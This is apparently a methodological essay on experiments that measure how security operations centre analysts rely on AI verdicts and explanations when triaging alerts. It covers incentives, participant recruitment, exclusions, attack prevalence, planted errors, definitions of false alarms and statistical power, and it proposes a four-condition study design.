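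Bono ranked participants on speed and accuracy, multiplied the two rankings, and paid $85 to the top 10%, $70 to the next 10%, $55 to the next and $35 to everyone else who made a proper effort. A correct decision earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, and a perfect score was 40. Someone in the Aware group, which saw the AI's verdicts, could have scored 35 by copying them all without opening an email. The published error rates imply that the group averaged about 33.

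Copying the AI would therefore have beaten the average on accuracy and taken almost no time. Bono mentions safeguards against bad-faith work, and most analysts probably didn't do this calculation, but the pay still gave them a reason to rely on the AI and may have caused some of the over-reliance in the trial. SOCs also press analysts to work quickly, but they hold them responsible for missed attacks.

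Other ways of paying have different drawbacks. Moosmann and colleagues did not reward good performance, for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether everyone tried their best. A $15 gift card for an interview of up to 70 minutes will mostly attract people who would have talked anyway.

### Can students or novices stand in for analysts?

The best direct comparison of novices and professionals comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), which reports two trials of Copilot, Microsoft's LLM assistant for security work. The researchers first tested 149 novices recruited through the freelance site Upwork, with no security expertise required, and then 147 security professionals recruited through a staffing agency. They gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of each group. Everyone investigated simulated attacks,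 answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary.

| Result | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score without Copilot (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Score with Copilot (out of 15) | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Gain in accuracy | 35% | 7% |
| Time saved overall, at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |
| Time saved on choosing a response | 19% | −26% (slower) |
| Wanted Copilot next time | 93% | 97% |

Testing only novices would have overstated the accuracy gain for professionals fivefold. The two groups saved similar amounts of time overall, but professionals were slower with Copilot when choosing how to respond to an attack. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Ratings were nearly identical in the two groups, so a researcher using ratings alone would have concluded that novices were excellent substitutes for professionals.

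The two trials ran a few months apart. The professionals had to work without their usual tools, which may have lowered their scores. Participants used Copilot as a general assistant and didn't have to accept or reject its verdict on an alert, so the results don't show whether novices over-rely on wrong verdicts more than professionals do.

No study seems to have made that comparison for alert explanations. Rajhans tested 12 analysts and 12 students on the same task but didn't publish separate error rates for them. The experiments with fact-checking and word puzzles used only members of the public. Moosmann and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which seven people of unclear background represented "potential cybersecurity analysts".

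Novices are plausibly more prone to over-rely on explanations, since they know less that could contradict them. But in Bono's trial, first-year analysts found more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Until someone runs a direct comparison, it seems reasonable to use students without SOC experience to find confusing wording or a badly placed button, but not to estimate how often analysts will accept a wrong verdict. This limit doesn't apply to the students whom Banstola and colleagues studied, who had SOC jobs and closed real tickets.

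Some evaluations have no participants. Chowdhury and Tanvir used fixed rules in place of analysts. At the same NDSS Symposium workshop, Okazawa, Kanaoka and Yamamoto presented a method for checking SOC tools against 11 criteria, using a simulated stream of alerts. They tried it on an open-source SIEM and found too little context and inconsistent guidance. Analysts often complain about these problems, but the findings match their complaints partly because the criteria came from earlier studies of SOC work. The method is repeatable and could catch known faults before analysts waste time on them, but it can't measure how analysts respond to an explanation.

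### Removing people after random assignment

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial. If researchers then remove people for low scores, the groups may no longer be comparable, because the AI can affect who scores low.

Bono removed 13 participants who scored below 40%: three from the Aware group, four from the Control group, and six from the Blind group, which worked through the same queue as the Aware group without seeing verdicts. Careless participants were more likely to be removed from the Control group, where they had nothing to copy, than from the Aware group, where they could get 23 of 25 emails right by copying the AI. The rule could therefore make the Control group look more careful than it was.

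Bono describes scores below 40% as significantly below guessing. But if the score is the share of correct answers, about 11% of people who guessed at random on 25 emails would score that low, and the other 89% would stay in the study. Someone who clicked "not malicious" every time would also stay in, because 20 of the 25 emails were harmless.

The main finding on over-reliance doesn't depend on these exclusions. Even if all four people removed from the Control group had missed the attack that the AI wrongly cleared, and all three removed from the Aware group had caught it, the miss rates would be about 23% in the Control group and 44% in the Aware group, still a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. Bono also reports that the exclusions didn't affect the qualitative results.

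Exclusions may have mattered more in the Copilot trial with novices. Edelman's slides give an accuracy gain of 44%, but the paper gives 35% and explains that the researchers changed their data-cleaning rules after an earlier draft. The slides probably use the older figure, in which case the decision about whose answers to keep changed the main result by nine percentage points. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the rules in advance and publishing the results with and without the excluded participants.

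### Employers, secrecy and ethics review

An employer's support makes a study possible, but it can also make it awkward for employees to refuse. Moosmann and colleagues told participants that the exercise was voluntary, anonymous and not an assessment of their work. But it took place in groups, on site and with management's knowledge, so colleagues could probably tell who had stayed away. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a team of 12. The paper mentions that one person had dropped out of university, which might be enough for a colleague to identify them.

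*Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of cybersecurity on US military ships, recruited the researchers' peers and supervisors but none of their subordinates. The researchers already knew many of the participants, so they paid nobody to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Dedicated cyber officers couldn't discuss their jobs in unclassified settings, so the researchers interviewed 20 other service members instead, and the sample lacked the people with the most relevant experience.

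Confidentiality also limits which AI models researchers can test. Kramer and colleagues used Google's own model because the incident records were too sensitive to send to another company. Banstola and colleagues ran fairly small open models on a computer inside the SOC so that no names or internal addresses left the network. Both choices protected the organisation but ruled out many stronger models.

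Ethics review also varied. University ethics boards approved the studies by Banstola and colleagues and by Rastogi and colleagues. Google doesn't require such approval and had its own experts in ethics, law and privacy review the study plan. Moosmann and colleagues' institutions had no formal review process at the time, so the researchers followed published guidelines. None of this suggests that anyone was harmed, but an outside board may be more willing than an employer to ask whether managers could find out which analysts made mistakes.

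### Getting access to a SOC

The most practical advice comes from *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues about two graduate students' six months in a company's SOC. The students' most useful ally was an internal advocate, an employee who introduced them to staff and explained how the organisation worked. At first they sent some requests without involving the advocate, but they soon learned that naming this person or copying them into an email was enough to get approval. Later, staff contacted the students directly, without checking with the advocate.

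The students also asked for access in stages. They arrived with a demonstration that used invented company data, so they could show analysts something before they had permission to see real records. They spent about a month watching staff and talking to them, then requested access to databases and servers and submitted a formal proposal to run LLMs on the company's systems. They handled real alerts, which taught them the work and earned them some credibility. They spoke to the legal and AI governance teams, whose objections could have stopped the project later.

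Analysts' time remained scarce. Work on one tool slowed because the analysts involved belonged to two teams. Analysts rarely wrote down their search methods until the SOC director required it. A director's backing works, but researchers should keep it separate from consent, because an analyst may not feel free to refuse a director. Hahn and colleagues obtained oral consent and told participants they could withdraw at any time without penalty.

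This approach is labour-intensive, since two people worked for six months to study one organisation. It also provides little data on what happens afterwards. A month after the students left, the researchers followed up with three analysts, and two said the tools were still in use.

Training exercises might be a cheaper way to recruit analysts. When Moosmann and colleagues shared their results with participants, some said they had learned something, and the researchers recommend that SOCs run similar exercises regularly. If several SOCs used the same set of alerts and planted errors, researchers could combine the results and reach the 40 or so analysts per group that a single SOC can't supply. The exercises would also include beginners, because they need the training most. Employers would probably make attendance compulsory, so researchers would have to ask each analyst separately for permission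 to use their answers.

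## Problems of testing in controlled settings

A study can recruit the right analysts and still produce misleading results if its tasks differ too much from their actual work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that research on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or relies on mostly artificial checking tasks. Artificial tasks are useful, but each departure from real work can bias the results, and researchers can correct only some of these biases.

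### Missing tools and local knowledge

Analysts who can't search the logs or ask a colleague have less evidence for checking an AI's verdict. An experiment that removes these resources will probably understate how well analysts work without the AI and overstate how much they rely on it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, for example, Bono's analysts worked only from saved evidence. In their normal work, they might also have checked who else had received the message.

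In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) came much closer to normal conditions. They copied a SOC's SIEM, filled it with two and a half weeks of a customer's alerts and logs, and let four Tier 1 analysts use their usual outside lookups. The analysts classified 36 of 40 alerts correctly.

The paper attributes three of the four mistakes to the experimental setup, but its descriptions clearly support this for only one. In that case, an analyst dismissed an attack because the attacker's server was no longer active. The alert was old, which may well be why the server was inactive. Of the other analysts, one had the right information but misjudged it, another recognised a failed attack but chose the wrong label, and a third relied on a default search that covered only 30 minutes either side of the alert. Researchers could prevent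 the first mistake by saving the results of outside lookups when the alert first appears. Local knowledge is harder to supply, and the best remedy is to use recent alerts from the participants' own SOC, as Moosmann and colleagues did.

### Short sessions

Moosmann and colleagues allowed about five minutes per case, which most participants said was too little. Analysts in the study by Kersten and colleagues took a median of ten minutes per alert (range 3 to 44), although they were thinking aloud, which slows people down.

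Time pressure may push analysts towards accepting the AI's verdict. But a short session leaves no time for analysts to get bored, or to come to trust the AI over weeks of correct verdicts. If the AI is usually right, a single session without a tight time limit probably understates over-reliance. A better test would spread several sessions over a few weeks, let analysts set their own pace in each, and compare the first session with the last.

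### No lasting responsibility for mistakes

Kersten and colleagues assured participants that taking part would not affect their daily work. This is good ethical practice, but analysts who face no consequences for missing an attack have less reason to check carefully. At work, fear of blame can make them overcautious. In interviews for Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives*, some practitioners said that analysts who monitor other companies' networks report many alarms to customers just to be safe. Experiments without consequences may therefore produce more missed attacks and fewer escalations than real work.

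Researchers can partly replace responsibility with points or pay. Bono's scoring gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so calling an email malicious was the better choice only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. If an analyst knew only that the AI had cleared the email, and this left a 5% chance of an attack, accepting the verdict would earn 0.95 points on average and rejecting it 0.2. Rejecting it would be better only if catching an attack were worth more than 19 points, a value that may be reasonable for an email to someone who approves payments.

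The points should therefore reflect the consequences of decisions in the SOC that the experiment is meant to represent. A senior analyst could also discuss a few decisions with each participant afterwards, without telling the participant's manager. But rewards may not be enough if attacks are very rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

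### Forced choice without escalation

If the only options are "malicious" and "not malicious", an analyst who isn't sure has to guess, and it's easy to follow the AI's verdict. Studies that force this choice therefore probably overstate over-reliance. They may also overstate how often analysts reject correct verdicts, because some of the analysts who did so would have escalated instead if they could.

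If a study added an "escalate" button without a penalty, participants could escalate everything difficult. Each escalation should take away points or time, because escalating at work takes up a senior analyst's time. Moosmann and colleagues also stopped participants from talking to each other, which isolated individual reasoning but removed another normal way of resolving doubt.

### Awareness of being tested

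Participants who know they are in an experiment may expect mistakes and look harder for them, so over-reliance could be worse at work than in studies. But looking harder doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. The researchers tracked their gaze and physiological signals, so participants must have known they were being observed. Yet they were often highly confident when they missed defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't expose the fault, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

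Researchers can reduce this awareness by putting test alerts into analysts' ordinary queues, after getting their consent to occasional tests over the coming months. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to do this by injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC's monitoring systems and measuring how well the SOC performs. Kersten and colleagues used this method to add ten malware attacks to their copied SIEM.

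### Rare attacks and rare AI errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports a similar effect with email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

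Prevalence, the share of alerts that are malicious, was about 12% in Microsoft's original sample of emails but 20% in the queues that analysts saw. Bono argues that this difference doesn't matter because the results for malicious and harmless emails were calculated separately and can be reweighted for any prevalence. But the reweighting assumes that analysts would miss the same share of attacks whether attacks were common or rare, and researchers who study prevalence dispute this. Still, the change from 12% to 20% is modest and probably had a small effect on the group without AI.

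The share of malicious emails among those the AI cleared matters more. In the trial, that share was 5%. It would fall to about 2.7% if only 12% of all emails were malicious, assuming the AI caught the same share of attacks and its "malicious" verdicts were equally reliable. If the AI also caught 95% of attacks instead of 80%, it would fall to 0.7%. A more accurate AI lets fewer attacks through, but analysts may be more likely to miss each one. The trial's 46% miss rate for wrongly cleared attacks could therefore understate the rate in normal work.

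*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how rarity changes people's decisions. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding weapons in baggage scans. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

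Applying that figure to alerts is risky. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, and analysts often get no such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even become more willing to report a rare category. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and few of the experiments tested prevalence between 10% and 30%. Reading logs also differs from searching an image. Analysts probably do become less likely to report an attack when attacks are rare, but these studies can't establish by how much.

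An experiment with a realistic share of attacks would take too long. If 1% of alerts were attacks, an analyst would have to judge 1,000 alerts to see ten attacks, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes per alert. A more practical approach is to give one group a queue with 20% attacks and another a queue with 5%, and check whether the miss rate differs between the groups.

Planting attacks in a live queue also raises the prevalence of attacks, which can alter the vigilance researchers want to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether adding test cases reduces misses. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. Researchers who plant attacks only to measure performance should do so infrequently.

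### How researchers make planted errors

To study how analysts respond to wrong verdicts, researchers need wrong verdicts with believable explanations. Bono's ten wrong "not malicious" verdicts and five wrong "malicious" ones used general rationales taken from other emails. One rationale in the paper for judging an email safe is partly that its branding looks professional and it makes no suspicious requests, which could also be true of many successful imitations.

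The choice of emails may matter even more than the wording. The AI had recognised all ten wrongly cleared emails as attacks, so they may have been easier than average. An AI's real mistakes are likely to involve attacks that closely resemble normal messages. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports that people were least accurate on the phishing emails most similar to legitimate ones. Analysts would therefore probably miss more of an AI's natural errors than of Bono's planted ones, with or without the AI's help. It is harder to predict whether the gap between the groups would grow or shrink.

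Suppose a researcher wants the AI to wrongly clear the clerk's logins from Leeds and Singapore. The researcher might plant an error by reversing the verdict and writing that the activity matches normal travel, although the log shows an unknown device. In a natural error, the AI might mistake the intruder's server for the company's VPN because both belong to the same hosting provider. An analyst could catch the planted error from the log alone, but would have to check the company's list of VPN addresses to catch the natural one.

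Collecting natural errors requires many labeled examples. At 12% prevalence, experts would have to label roughly 420 emails to find 50 attacks, and an AI that misses a fifth of attacks would miss about ten of those. Bono's sample of 93 emails had only 11 attacks, so even an AI with that miss rate had about a 9% chance of missing none of them. Where attacks are much rarer, researchers could run the AI on injected attacks and keep the ones it gets wrong. The AI would still produce the mistakes and explanations itself, although the attacks would be artificial.

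In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used real classification errors to test a tool that suggests relevant evidence. However, they chose the alerts so that a classifier had misclassified half of them, a far higher error rate than a SOC would tolerate. The most useful test would use real errors at a realistic rate.

### What counts as a false alarm

A rule that detects password guessing may fire because the company's own security team is running a test. The rule has worked correctly, but there is no attack. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger and found that practitioners attribute most so-called false positives to benign triggers. Some analysts count these as false alarms, while others use that term only for rules that fire by mistake.

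Studies also differ in how they classify failed attacks. The SOC that worked with Kersten and colleagues classified them as "not interesting", so one analyst who correctly recognised a failed attack was still marked wrong for labelling it "interesting". Moosmann and colleagues, by contrast, counted a malicious script as a true alarm even though security software had already quarantined it.

These disputed cases can outnumber the clear ones. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. About 0.01% came from successful attacks, at least 27% from failed attempts and 49% from benign triggers.

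An invented set of 100 alerts shows how much the definition matters. It contains one successful attack, 27 failed attacks, 49 benign triggers and 23 cases where the rule fired by mistake. The AI labels the 28 attacks "malicious" and the other 72 alerts "not malicious".

| Question used to define a true alarm | True alarms | False alarms | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone attempt an attack? | 28 | 72 | 100% |
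| Did an attack succeed? | 1 | 99 | 73% |
| Did the rule detect the activity it was written for? | 77 | 23 | 51% |

An analyst who accepted every AI verdict would get the same three accuracy scores as the AI. Under the first definition, the AI made no mistakes, so the analyst couldn't have over-relied on it. Under the second, the analyst would have accepted 27 wrong verdicts, and under the third, 49.

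Researchers should therefore tell participants which definition applies and record more than two categories. Microsoft's Sentinel, a SIEM, already separates true positives from activity that is "suspicious but expected", divides false positives into those caused by faulty alert logic and those caused by incorrect data, and has an "undetermined" option. A study could ask analysts what happened and, separately, what they would do about it. At least two experts should label each alert independently, and researchers should report results with and without the alerts the experts disagreed on.

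### How precise a small experiment can be

In Rajhans's study, 24 people each judged four alerts with a confidence display and got 65% right. That makes 96 decisions. If they were all independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 96) = 0.095, or about 9.5 percentage points.

But decisions by the same person tend to be alike, because some people are better at the task than others. Four decisions from one analyst therefore carry less information than one decision from each of four analysts. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2, the effective sample size is

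96 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2) = 60.

Rajhans doesn't report the correlation, but if it is 0.2, the margin rises to about 12 points, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 77%.

Rajhans used a repeated-measures design, in which every participant tries every type of explanation. This recovers some of the lost precision when researchers compare two types, because a strong analyst raises the scores for both and the advantage cancels out. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between two types would be about 17 points with two separate groups of 24 people, but about 12 points if the same 24 people tried both.

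When each participant works under several conditions, one condition can affect the next. People get faster with practice, and they may stay suspicious after catching an error. They also can't judge the same alert twice without remembering it, so each condition needs different alerts, and one set may be easier than another. Researchers can solve the problem of unequal difficulty by rotating the alerts among the conditions, so that different participants see each alert with different explanations.

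### Why alerts are also a sample

Researchers want to know about alerts in general, so the alerts they choose are a sample, just as the participants are. If everyone judges the same four alerts, adding more people makes the estimate for those four more precise, but researchers still learn little about other alerts. Suppose accuracy varies from alert to alert with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with 1,000 participants, the margin of error from the choice of alerts alone is about 15 points with four alerts, compared with under 5 points with 40.

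The ContextBuddy study shows that a result can depend heavily on a few alerts. None of the 13 participants correctly classified the false alarm they were given without the tool, while seven did so with a single round of suggestions. False alarms account for almost two-thirds of the tool's total gain in accuracy, although each participant judged only one per condition.

Most of the gain may even have come from a single alert. On its own, ContextBuddy correctly classified only one of the study's three false alarms. If that alert was one of the two in this comparison, about half the participants would have seen it with the tool's help, which fits the seven correct answers. Singh and colleagues matched the alerts across conditions by their technical features, but alerts with similar features can still differ in difficulty.

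The evidence from Moosmann and colleagues' six cases is less clear on this point. Correct decisions per case ranged from 9 to 12 out of 12, which could easily be due to chance. Correct explanations ranged from 1 to 8, which is much stronger evidence that some cases were harder to explain than others. A suitable statistical model would allow for differences among both people and alerts.

### A design that separates verdict from explanation

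Comparing four conditions would separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the verdict it accompanies. The table uses the Leeds and Singapore login as an example.

| Condition | What the analyst sees in addition to the evidence |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Verdict only | "Malicious" |
| Verdict with explanation | "Malicious. The second session used an unknown device and created a forwarding rule." |
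| Verdict with irrelevant explanation | "Malicious. The clerk works in accounts, and attackers often target staff who handle payments." |

The irrelevant explanation serves as a placebo because it is true and sounds reasonable but would apply equally to every login the clerk makes. If it increases acceptance of wrong verdicts as much as the real explanation does, analysts are probably responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content. A useful explanation should lead analysts to accept fewer wrong verdicts than they would if shown the verdict alone, without making them reject more correct ones. Before the experiment, a separate group of analysts should confirm that the irrelevant explanations are about as plausible and as long as the real ones.

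In one workable version, 60 analysts would each judge 80 alerts, 20 in each condition. Each set of 20 would contain four attacks, two of them wrongly cleared by the AI, and 16 harmless alerts, two of them wrongly flagged. The AI would therefore be right on 80% of the alerts. Analysts could accept, reject or escalate each verdict, with a fixed penalty for escalating. In the condition without AI, they would close the alert, confirm it as a threat or escalate it.

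Analysts would complete each condition in a separate session, in an order that varies between analysts. An analyst who notices the irrelevant explanations might distrust the real ones later, so researchers should also compare the first sessions separately. The alerts should come from a pool of about 400, including at least 40 attacks that the AI actually cleared, so that the result doesn't depend on a few cases.

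Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish:

- the main outcome, which would be the share of wrongly cleared attacks that analysts close
- the other outcomes, including rejected correct verdicts, escalations, time and total cost
- the definition of a true alarm and the cost of each error
- the rules for excluding participants

At five minutes per alert, each session would take two hours, including 20 minutes for instructions and questions. Each analyst would spend eight hours over four sessions, and all the analysts together would spend 480 hours, or 12 working weeks for one person. At the ten-minute median in Kersten and colleagues' study, the total would be 880 hours. Two experts would need another 133 hours to label the pool at ten minutes per alert, and more time to find 40 natural misses.

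Even this experiment would not detect small effects. Each condition would produce 120 decisions on wrongly cleared attacks. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points between two conditions, though variation among alerts would reduce that chance somewhat. It could detect an effect like the 29-point gap in Microsoft's trial, but probably not a five-point reduction in misses.

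### What only a field study could add

The four-condition experiment would show how explanations affect analysts who read them, but not whether analysts would open them during a normal shift, which they rarely did at Sandia, or how trust changes over months of mostly correct verdicts. It also couldn't reproduce the local knowledge analysts build up or the pressure of a growing queue.

Mistakes are hard to find in field studies. In a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day, 0.01% of them real attacks, an AI that missed a fifth of the attacks would wrongly clear one about every 11 days. That is one alert in 50,000, so reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would almost never find one. Researchers would have to inject attacks into the live queue and record which ones both the AI and the analysts let through. Someone outside the shift would need a list of the injected attacks so they could step in before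 an analyst disabled a real account or called a colleague at night.
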